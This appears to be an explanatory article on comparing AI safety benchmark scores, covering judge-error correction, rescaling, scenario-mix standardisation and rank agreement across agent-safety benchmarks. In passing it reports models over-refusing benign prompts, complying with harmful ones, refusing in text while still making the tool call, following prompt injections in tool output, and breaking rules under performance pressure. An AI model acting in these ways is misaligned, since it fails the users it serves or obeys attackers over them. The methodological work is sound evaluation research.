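This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language-model judges. The estimator requires a judge that does better than chance, so TPR must exceed FPR. In the example, it turns both 10.8% and 23% back into 10%. The result is negative when the observed rate is below the judge's supposed false positive rate, which can happen by chance or because the error rates don't fit this model's answers.

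The correction can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose suite A uses the lenient judge and suite B the strict one. Model 1 is 90% safe on suite A, so its observed unsafe rate is 10% and its corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 9.1%. Model 2 is 80% safe on suite B, so its observed unsafe rate is 20% and its corrected rate is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 6.3%. Model 1 appears 10 points safer than Model 2 before the correction and 2.8 points less safe after it.

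The new order isn't reliable either, because the correction adds noise. TPR and FPR have to come from a sample of answers that people have labelled, and a small sample gives only rough values. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the margin of error. If r is the observed rate over n answers, and people have labelled m₁ unsafe and m₀ safe answers, the standard error is approximately

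SE(α) = √( r(1 − r)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ ) / (TPR − FPR).

With 100 safe and 100 unsafe labelled answers, the margin of error for model 2 is ±8.8 points, compared with ±3.1 if the judge's error rates were known exactly. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false positive rate, since most of model 2's answers are safe. Labelling 400 safe answers instead of 100 would cut the margin to ±5.2 points, while labelling more unsafe ones would barely reduce it. With 100 labels of each kind for both judges, the difference between the models is 2.8 ± 11.4 points, so the data no longer show which model is safer.

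### Why each model needs its own calibration

Using one judge for every model makes the marking uniform, but the judge may still make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Its TPR and FPR must therefore be 0.76 and 0.16 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. On the second system, the judge correctly flags more successful attacks but also wrongly flags more failed ones. These differences cancel out in its accuracy, but both raise the reported success rate.

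Judges treat models differently in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges often mistook a distinctive safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several judges with human labels and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model and the attack. Its human labellers labelled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, so its figures don't give the error rates on a full set of answers.

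*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when evaluators measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct every model's score. The test used biology questions with known answers, so the models' true accuracy was known. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points.

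The correction made things worse because of how it scales differences between models. When two models share the same TPR and FPR, the corrected difference is the observed difference divided by TPR − FPR. Since TPR − FPR is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, a shared correction enlarges the observed difference and can never reverse it. If the judge has put the models in the wrong order, the correction widens the gap in the wrong direction.

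Correcting each model with its own error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval of more than 100 points, from −64 to +53. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, with a TPR − FPR of 0.09, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error. A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the human labels for one model and uses the judge only to adjust them:

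corrected rate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

The weight λ shrinks towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge leaves the human figure almost unchanged. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its margin of 14.9 points was too large. Fiedler concludes that no correction fully makes up for a judge this poor, and that the evaluator should weaken the claim.

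Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between the models. A large difference is a clear warning against using a shared correction, but a small one doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will work. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, TPR − FPR is 0.60 for both systems, yet a shared correction would still produce a difference of 23 points between two equally safe systems. Comparing TPR and FPR separately would reveal the problem.

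### Floors, ceilings and rescaling

Many scoring rules can't use their whole range. The floor is the score a model gets with none of the quality the test is meant to measure, such as the 25% that guessing gives on a multiple-choice test with four options. The ceiling is the best score a model could realistically get. Judge errors can also raise the floor and lower the ceiling. With the strict judge, a completely unsafe model would on average score 5% safe and a perfectly safe one 85%.

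The floor can be surprisingly high. R-Judge is a benchmark that gives a model records of agents' behaviour and asks whether each one is unsafe. Its headline measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1, and its precision equals π, the share of records that really are unsafe. Its score is therefore

F1 = 2 × π × 1 / (π + 1) = 2π / (1 + π).

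In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this to R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% of which are unsafe. Always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones. o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702 because it missed many unsafe ones.

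This floor also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If 80% were unsafe, the same strategy would score 0.89, and if 10% were, it would score 0.18. An F1 of 0.75 could therefore be impressive on one benchmark and below the floor on another. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model gets right, is always 0.5 for this strategy.

A common way to allow for different floors and ceilings is to rescale each score:

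rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The result is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. A score of 62.5% on the four-option test becomes 0.5, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. The correction for judge errors rescales scores in the same way, with FPR as the floor and TPR as the ceiling.

However, rescaling can't fix a poor measure. O3-mini's balanced accuracy of 0.76 rescales to 0.52, while its F1 rescales to (0.702 − 0.690) / (1 − 0.690) = 0.04. Both calculations use the same answers and the correct floor for each measure, but the first score is about halfway between the floor and a perfect score, while the second is barely above the floor. They differ because the two measures weigh missed unsafe records against false alarms differently, and rescaling doesn't change that.

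Rescaling also can't recover information that the scorer has discarded. If every model's unsafe rate lies between 0.95 and 1, stretching that range to run from 0 to 1 multiplies both the differences between models and the noise by 20. Rescaling can't reconcile different definitions of harm either. A scorer that flags any ethical concern and one that requires specific harmful details may disagree about individual answers, and changing the scale would not make them agree.

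Finally, the ceiling may be arbitrary. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts results from 158 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100. For measures with no maximum, it sets the ceiling at 1.25 times the best score so far, which gives the current leader 80. Suppose the best raw score is 400 and another model has 300. The ceiling is then 500, and the other model gets 60. If a new model later reaches 600, the ceiling rises to 750 and the other model drops to 40, although its raw score is still 300. Rescaled scores from different dates are comparable only if the ceiling has stayed the same.

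### Rescoring stored answers under another benchmark's rule

If the original answers still exist, scoring them again is better than rescaling the existing scores. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which reuses stored answers, from re-generation, which collects new ones. Re-scoring isolates the effect of the scoring rule because nothing else changes.

*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a disagreement between benchmarks different scoring rules can explain. It audits GSO and SWE-fficiency, which both test how well agents can make existing software run faster. Eight agents appear on both leaderboards. The rank correlation between the leaderboards was only 0.452, and 9 of the 28 pairs of agents were ordered differently.

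Their scoring rules are very different. GSO counts the tasks on which an agent's code is correct and at least as fast as an expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's on each task and takes the harmonic mean of these ratios, which gives very low ratios far more weight than high ones. A failed task can have a ratio as low as 0.001. If an agent matched the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and got 0.001 on the other, its score would be 498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33 instead of 1. In the actual results, each agent's worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in its score.

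When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results under a rule like GSO's, the correlation with GSO's ranking rose to 0.762 and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to six. The scoring rule therefore explained part of the disagreement. The six remaining reversals must have other causes, such as the different tasks or chance.

Rescoring in the other direction, with the harmonic mean for both benchmarks, made the agreement worse. The correlation was 0.238, and 11 pairs were reversed. Using the same scoring rule therefore doesn't guarantee better agreement, especially if a few extreme results dominate the scores. Eight agents are too few for precise estimates, and the study measures the speed of code, not safety, but the method applies to any benchmark with stored results.

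Berriche and colleagues found a similar problem in cybersecurity. Two pairs of closely related tasks ranked the same ten models quite differently, largely because one benchmark gave partial credit and the other marked each answer right or wrong. A safety benchmark that rates harm from 1 to 5 and one that gives a yes-or-no verdict could disagree for the same reason.

### What to do with two scores from different scorers

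The best approach is to obtain the stored answers from both benchmarks and mark them all with one scorer. The judge model, its instructions, the rubric and the threshold should all stay the same, since Zhang's results show that even rephrasing the instructions can matter. Repeating this with a second reasonable scorer is worthwhile, because if the models' order changes, the data don't support a ranking.

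The evaluator should then calibrate the judge separately for each model. People label a random sample of the model's answers, including answers the judge marked as safe, because flagged answers alone can't show how many unsafe ones the judge missed. The labels give the judge's TPR and FPR on each model's answers, and the corrected rates should have margins of error that include the uncertainty in both. If TPR − FPR is close to zero for either model, the evaluator needs a better judge or enough human labels to score the answers without one.

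Sometimes only one of these steps is possible. An evaluator who has stored answers but no human labels can put the scores on a common scale but can't rule out that the judge is harder on one model. If there are human labels but the scores come from two different scorers, the evaluator can correct each score separately. This works only if the people labelling both sets use the same definition of harm, because a judge's error rates depend on that definition.

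If neither step is possible, the levels shouldn't be compared, however many items each benchmark contains.

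## Adjusting for a different mix of scenarios

Suite A consists mostly of direct harmful requests and suite B mostly of agent tasks, so two equally safe models can get different scores from them even if both suites use the same scorer and every answer is valid. A reader who has each model's results for each scenario type can calculate how much of the gap comes from the mix and recompute both scores using the same mix.

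### A score as shares times rates

When every item counts equally, a benchmark score is a weighted average of the model's rates on the different types of scenario:

score = Σ (share of items of type k) × (safe rate on type k).

Suppose both models are safe on 95% of direct requests and 70% of agent tasks. Model 1's score on suite A is then 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90%, and model 2's score on suite B is 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. These are the scores from the original example, so the whole ten-point gap could come from the mix. When there are two scenario types and the models are equally safe on each, the gap is the difference between the suites' shares of direct requests times the difference between the safety rates for the two types, here 0.4 × 25 = 10 points.

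Different mixes can also put the models in the wrong order. Suppose model 2 is safe on 97% of direct requests and 75% of agent tasks. It is now safer than model 1 on both types, but its score on suite B is 0.4 × 97 + 0.6 × 75 = 83.8%, below model 1's 90% on suite A. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Adjusting for a different mix can reverse a trend, as it does with US death rates. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, report that the death rate rose from 852.2 to 880.0 per 100,000 people between 1979 and 1995. The population was getting older, and older people die at higher rates. With the age mix held constant, the death rate fell from 577.0 to 503.9.

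Safety benchmarks differ in their mix of scenarios. Of the five compared in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), GretelAI concentrates on privacy and WildGuardMix on self-harm. There is also good reason to treat direct requests and agent tasks as separate types. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models with 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of its safety when it could call tools. Models sometimes refused a request in text but still made the tool call.

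### Splitting a gap into mix and rates

In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a method for explaining why two populations have different death rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out its simplest form, which splits the gap between two averages into a part that comes from composition and a part that comes from the rates:

gap = Σ (average of the two rates × difference in shares) + Σ (average of the two shares × difference in rates).

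For the 6.2-point gap between model 1's 90% and model 2's 83.8%, the calculation is:

| Type | Shares in A and B | Rates of models 1 and 2 | Part from mix | Part from rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 80%, 40% | 95%, 97% | 96 × 0.4 = +38.4 | 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2 |
| Agent tasks | 20%, 60% | 70%, 75% | 72.5 × (−0.4) = −29.0 | 0.4 × (−5) = −2.0 |
| Total | | | +9.4 | −3.2 |

The difference in mix gives model 1 a 9.4-point advantage and the difference in rates gives model 2 a 3.2-point advantage, so model 1 is ahead by 6.2 points. Only the total of the mix column has a clear meaning, because a larger share of one scenario type always means a smaller share of another.

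Kitagawa also gave a three-part version. With model 2's rates and suite B's shares as the baseline, the mix contributes +8.8 points and the rates −3.8. The remaining +1.2 is an interaction, which arises because the shares and the rates both differ. The two-part version splits the interaction equally between the mix and the rates.

The method needs only the shares and the rates, so a reader can apply it to any two published tables that break results down by the same types. Economists use a more general version, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps between men and women. *Decomposing mental health inequities* applies it to differences in mental health between ethnic groups and genders in the UK, and notes that the part not explained by composition includes the effect of anything the researchers did not observe. Similarly, if suite B had a stricter scorer or harder agent tasks,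 the calculation would attribute the resulting drop in model 2's rates to model 2.

### Standardising two scores step by step

Kitagawa's method explains the gap between two scores, while direct standardisation recalculates both scores using the same mix of scenarios. According to *Age Standardization of Rates* (Ahmad, Boschi-Pinto and colleagues, 2001), the actuary F. G. P. Neison introduced direct standardisation in 1844, in a dispute over how to compare the health of English districts whose populations differed in age.

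The first step is to assign every item in both suites to one set of types. Benchmarks rarely use the same categories, so this takes judgement. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) records every decision and keeps the original label beside the new one, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the mapping. Where an original label covers two new categories, as in a Hausa dataset that combines hate speech and harassment, the paper records both and flags the problem. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark built from several older datasets, has an "Others" class for items that fit no other category, which avoids forcing them into a misleading one.

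Large collections need automatic labelling. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks, in which a small language model labels each item's subject with 87% accuracy. Errors at a similar rate can make equally safe models look different. Suppose the two models are again equally safe (95% on direct requests and 70% on agent tasks), but the labeller gets 10% of the items of each type wrong. In suite A, the items labelled as agent tasks would be 18 real agent tasks and 8 direct requests, and model 1 would appear safe on 77.7% of them. In suite B, where real agent tasks are far more common, model 2 would appear safe on 71.7%. After standardisation to equal shares, model 1 would still appear 4.4 points safer than model 2.

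The rates for each scenario type come next, with their counts. In the reversal example, model 1 gave safe answers to 76 of 80 direct requests and 14 of 20 agent tasks. Model 2 gave safe answers to 388 of 400 direct requests and 450 of 600 agent tasks.

The evaluator then chooses a common mix and recombines the rates. If wₖ is the weight of type k in the common mix and rₖ is the model's rate on it, the standardised score is

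Σ wₖ × rₖ.

With equal weights, model 1 gets 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 = 82.5% and model 2 gets 0.5 × 97 + 0.5 × 75 = 86%. Model 2 now correctly ranks higher, since it scores higher on both kinds of scenario.

The last step is the margin of error. For a type with nₖ independent items, the standard error of the standardised score is

SE = √( Σ wₖ² × rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ ).

If items share templates, each nₖ should be the effective size, not the raw count. The results for three common mixes are:

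| Common mix (direct / agent) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 20, as in suite A | 90.0% | 92.6% | 2.6 ± 5.7 points |
| 50 / 50 | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 ± 10.5 points |
| 40 / 60, as in suite B | 80.0% | 83.8% | 3.8 ± 12.4 points |

Model 2 is ahead under every mix, but the margin of error is always larger than the lead, so these data don't establish that model 2 is safer. The main weakness in the data is that suite A has only 20 agent tasks. Fourteen safe answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 48% to 85%, by the Wilson interval. Under the 50/50 mix, these tasks account for half the weight in model 1's score and more than 90% of the variance in the lead. If suite A had 200 agent tasks and the rates stayed the same, the margin of error would fall from ±10.5 to ±4.4 points.

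Real benchmarks often have few items for some scenario types. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) counts only 25 harassment items in HarmBench. An evaluator can merge such a type with a similar one or choose a shared mix that gives it little weight, but both change what the score measures, so collecting more items is better.

### Choosing the common mix

Statistics can't determine which mix is right. Anderson and Rosenberg write that there is no "correct" standard population, and that an adjusted rate is meaningful only in comparison with other rates adjusted to the same standard. When US statisticians changed the standard from the 1940 age mix to the 2000 age mix, the adjusted death rate for 1995 rose from 503.9 to 918.5 per 100,000, although the number of deaths stayed the same.

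If one model is safer on every type of scenario, it comes out ahead under every mix, and the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead. The choice matters much more when each model is safer on a different type. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) provides a real case. It gave six models eleven everyday tasks, each with a hidden hazard. In one, a lab worker asks a robot to put anything that needs to stay cold in the fridge, but the fridge is for reagents and one item is a Salmonella culture. Alt presented each task in six settings, from a chat question about what a robot should do to direct control of a simulated robot arm.

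DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 2% of chat episodes and 80% of episodes in the simulator. Claude Fable 5.2's unsafe rate stayed between 11% and 31% in all six settings, so DeepSeek had the lower rate in chat but the higher one in robot control.

Suppose an operator expects 90% of a model's work to be chat and 10% to be robot control. These percentages are deployment weights, because they follow expected use. If the operator also decides that an unsafe action by a robot is ten times as bad as unsafe advice in chat, the weights become proportional to 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 10, which gives 47% for chat and 53% for robot control.

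| Weights | Chat | Robot control | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 90% | 10% | 9.8% | between 11% and 31% |
| Severity | 47% | 53% | 43.1% | between 11% and 31% |

The first set of weights favours DeepSeek and the second favours Claude. DeepSeek's lead is small and, with only eleven tasks, could easily be noise, but Claude's is large. Deployment weights estimate how often a model will act unsafely in use, whereas severity weights give an index of harm, so the 43.1% is not a frequency.

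Reporting the weight at which the models' order changes lets a hospital lab and a chat service each compare the models using their own weights instead of someone else's. DeepSeek has the lower rate whenever robot control gets less than about 11% of the weight, and Claude has the lower rate whenever robot control gets more than about 38%. In between, which model has the lower rate depends on Claude's exact rate in each setting.

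Public health has the same problem. Ahmad and colleagues ranked countries by men's death rates from respiratory infections under three standard populations. Turkmenistan had the highest rate under one and Singapore under the other two. Russia ranked 9th under one and 13th under the others. The CDC, the US public health agency, reported that switching from the 1940 standard to the 2000 standard reduced the ratio of black to white mortality from 1.6 to 1.4, because the newer standard gives more weight to older people, among whom the racial difference is smaller.

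Taking a plain average is also a choice of weights. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues averaged the scores from five benchmarks. The smallest, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 prompts, and the largest, a test of social bias called BBQ, has 58,492 questions. Each benchmark counts for 20% of the result, so one SimpleSafetyTests prompt has as much weight as 585 BBQ questions. Pooling all the items is not obviously right either, because it would give BBQ about 59% of the weight and leave the three smallest benchmarks with less than 1% between them.

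Evaluators should fix the weights before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses them afterwards can often choose the winner. They should also publish the rates for each type of scenario, because a standardised score can hide large changes. In Anderson and Rosenberg's figures for cancer, the age-adjusted death rate barely changed between 1979 and 1995, although the rate fell by 33% among people under 25 and rose by 15% among those aged 65 and over.

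### Mix adjustments in AI evaluation

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses a composition adjustment in an audit of whether 21 open-weight models refuse more often when a prompt mentions a particular demographic group. The prompts come from ToxiGen, a benchmark with about 251,000 toxic and benign prompts about 13 groups. The proportion of toxic prompts varies by group, and models refuse toxic prompts more often than benign ones, so a group could have a higher refusal rate even if models treated every group alike.

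To correct for this, Al Hasan and Biswas calculated each group's refusal rate separately for toxic and benign prompts. They then combined every group's two rates using the benchmark's overall mix, which for ToxiGen is almost exactly half toxic and half benign. This is direct standardisation within a single benchmark, with demographic groups in place of suites.

The adjustment changed very little. For Llama-3-8B, the observed refusal rate was 1.16 points above the adjusted one for prompts about physical disability and 0.96 points below it for prompts about women. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, no group's rate moved by more than 0.02 points. (The paper's text mentions a gap of 2.16 points for the model Teuken, but the largest in its table is 0.88.)

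The formula keeps the group's own refusal rates and changes only the mix of scenarios, so the gap measures only the effect of the mix. It therefore doesn't support the paper's table, which describes a positive gap as over-protection of the group. Evidence of unequal treatment would have to come from comparing the adjusted rates with one another.

The audit also found that, across the models, the rate of refusing benign prompts was almost unrelated to the rate of complying with harmful ones (a correlation of −0.03). Al Hasan and Biswas report the two rates separately. Combining them into one error rate could make the order of two models depend on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The table uses two models' rates on OR-Bench, where 0.8% of prompts are harmful, and then reweights them to the mix of XSTest, where 44% are.

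| | Refuses benign prompts | Complies with harmful prompts | Errors with OR-Bench's mix | Errors with XSTest's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.5% | 13.3% |

With OR-Bench's mix, DeepSeek looks far better, even though it complies with almost a third of the harmful prompts. The ranking changes when harmful prompts make up about 27% of the total.

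Researchers have studied the effect of the scenario mix more often for capability than for safety. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* repeatedly drew test sets of 1,000 items under four sampling schemes and ran 15 models on them. A model's average accuracy varied across the schemes by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Almost 30% of model pairs swapped order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The top model on a test set matched to the needs of an English legal chatbot was different from the top model on a general-purpose mix.

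Reweighting doesn't always change the ranking. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) weighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in three ways: equally by subject, by each subject's number of items, and with double weight for 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. The models ranked in the same order each time, though their scores changed. Doubling some subjects' weight is a milder change than the one between suites A and B, where the share of agent tasks triples.

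Leaderboards based on users' votes also depend on what people happen to ask. In the data that *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) analysed, none of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. Feedback on deployed systems is even less representative, since users mostly respond when something has gone wrong. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) therefore estimates quality within groups of similar interactions and averages the results, weighting each group by its true size. It cites one deployed system where the correction raised estimated quality from 34% to 83%, a much larger change than the ten-point effect in suites A and B.

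### When standardisation fails

Standardisation assumes that only the mix of scenarios differs between the suites, and that a model's rate on each type would be the same in both. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) explicitly makes the same assumption when it reweights scores to match a model's expected use.

The calculation is impossible if a type appears in only one suite, because there is no rate to reweight. If suite A had no agent tasks, model 1's score under the 50/50 mix could be anything from 47.5% to 97.5%. The evaluator can still compare the models on the types that both suites contain, but should limit the conclusion to those types. A missing rate can also be mistaken for a perfect one. BOLD, one of the benchmarks in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, has 7,201 benign prompts and no toxic ones, so its cells for harmful compliance should be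 blank, but the results table lists a rate of 0.00 ± 0.00 for every model.

Types with the same name may have different content. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud but not on privacy, so a common "privacy" type could combine rates that measure different things. "Agent tasks" is at least as vague, since it covers both AM-Bench's office assistants and SayDo's robot arms. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer items in each, which widens the margin of error.

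Items of the same type can also differ greatly in difficulty. In two laboratory robot control tasks in SayDo's simulator, models acted unsafely in 3 of 60 episodes when the task was about pouring away leftover chemicals, and in 39 of 40 when the robot had just spilled a bacterial culture. A suite with more tasks like the second would make any model look worse, and standardising by type would not correct for this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* found a similar difference within HELM Safety, where models passed 67% of HarmBench's items and 92–94% of those in the easier refusal datasets.

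One remedy is to treat difficulty as another type. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) did this because its method of rewriting prompts in different styles could fail more often on hard questions and leave too many easy ones. It measured each question's difficulty by the average performance of all the models tested, grouped the questions by difficulty, and weighted the groups to restore the original proportions. This works when the same models have answered all the questions. Suites A and B have no models or items in common, so their results alone can't show whether model 2 scored lower on agent tasks because it is less safe or because the tasks were harder.

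## Checking whether benchmarks rank models alike and measure more than capability

If evaluators ran the same dozen models on suites A and B, they could check whether both suites rank the models in the same order, even if the scores were on different scales. If they also had scores for general ability, they could test whether a suite ranks models by safety or mostly by how capable they are.

### Agreement of rankings and agreement of levels

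Suppose five models get these safe rates on two benchmarks:

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark | Rank on the first | Rank on the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 70% | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 90% | 72% | 2 | 1 |
| R | 85% | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| S | 80% | 40% | 4 | 5 |
| T | 70% | 45% | 5 | 4 |

The levels differ by 18 to 40 points, but the orders are nearly the same. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

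ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Here four models each differ by one rank between the two orders, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. If the second order were the reverse of the first, ρ would be −1.

Checking whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order is a weaker test than checking whether they give similar scores, because it ignores the size of the differences. Two benchmarks could rank models identically even if the best model fails 1% of the items on one and 40% on the other. An official deciding whether a model is safe enough needs to know the failure rate itself. Rank agreement is often more useful to a customer choosing between models, who mainly needs the order, and the order can stay the same when a stricter threshold lowers every score. The evaluator still has to calibrate the judge for each model.

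Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested harm categories using two kinds of evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same thing, and discriminant evidence is weaker agreement between tests of different things. If a privacy benchmark ranks models much as a mathematics test does, it lacks discriminant evidence and may be measuring general ability.

### Four agent benchmarks on the same models

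In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can substitute for another. They ran four benchmarks with the official code and scorers on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows prompt injections in tool output. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes for a user. AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, but only five models had results.

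Eighteen models had usable results on the first three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently. Two of the models change places depending on the benchmark:

| Score (higher is safer) | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harmful tasks not completed | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| InjecAgent: hidden instructions resisted | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| R-Judge: safe records recognised as safe | 0.04 | 0.79 |

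Llama-3.1-8B has the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. It gave valid outputs for only 116 of the 300 InjecAgent items, so its InjecAgent score could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, depending on how the invalid outputs are counted. GPT-4.1-nano's score could range from 78% to 95%. These ranges don't overlap, so the invalid outputs can't explain why the two models rank in opposite orders on AgentHarm and InjecAgent.

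The general disagreement is also unlikely to be due to benchmarks having too few items. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into halves, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.96 after the usual correction for each half being shorter than the full benchmark.

### Why small panels mislead

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe. In their initial panel of seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour were also more willing to carry out harmful tasks.

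Chance can easily produce a correlation as large as the first one. If two rankings of n models are unrelated, ρ has a standard error of about

1 / √(n − 1).

If two sets of scores are unrelated, their correlation will still fall anywhere within roughly ±0.80 for seven models, ±0.48 for 18 and ±0.27 for 53, 95% of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven of their 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and the knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

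Even scores from 18 models don't show that AgentHarm and R-Judge are unrelated. Leaving out one developer's models at a time gave estimated correlations from −0.22 to +0.39. Models from the same developer tend to resemble one another, so 18 models from eight developers give less information than 18 unrelated ones.

### A newer panel with a doubtful column

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 agent-safety benchmarks and ran 12 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four of them: AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules under pressure to meet a performance target.

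Li and colleagues measured the agreement among all four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10, a value that random rankings would exceed 94% of the time. They conclude that the choice of benchmark can reverse a judgement about which model is safer.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. InjecAgent barely ranks the models, since 10 of the 11 with complete results have an attack success rate of zero. More seriously, the AgentDojo column may be reversed. It gives GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an attack success rate of 100%, which would make three of the strongest models the most vulnerable.

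Li and colleagues calculated this rate as one minus AgentDojo's "security" score, which is correct only if a high security score means that the agent resisted the attack. According to *AgentDojo* (2024), the check for each of the attacker's goals measures the attacker's success, so a high score would mean that the attack worked. The documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version with the same five task suites that Li and colleagues used, is ambiguous because it defines security as avoiding the attacker's goal but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets.

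Other results also make the 100% figures look odd. Inspect Evals lists attack success rates of 8.5% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o. VentureBeat reports that GPT-5.4-thinking scored 0.998 for robustness on OpenAI's own test of known prompt injections, where higher is better. These tests differ from Li and colleagues' set-up, so they don't prove that the column is reversed.

Li and colleagues attribute the 100% rates to capable agents following every instruction, including the attacker's. They also note that most of AgentDojo's task suites rank the models similarly. However, a reversed score would reverse the ranking in every suite, so this consistency can't show whether the score is reversed.

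The conclusion depends heavily on the column's direction. Recalculating W from the rounded scores in the paper gives about 0.15 with the column as printed and 0.45 with it reversed, or 0.19 and 0.56 with the standard correction for ties. Reversing the column would also change the strongest correlation between any two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, from −0.53 to +0.53. About half of the agreement with the column reversed would come from one model, Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 on every benchmark. Until someone checks the original logs, this study is weak evidence that the benchmarks disagree.

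### Separating safety from capability

Two safety benchmarks may rank models alike because both reward general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of this problem. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. For example, a developer could train a larger model and publish its higher score on a "safety" benchmark that mostly measures knowledge.

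Ren and colleagues calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the tests on the same scale, then used the weighted combination on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, as the capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

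| Benchmark | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgements | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | +0.79 |
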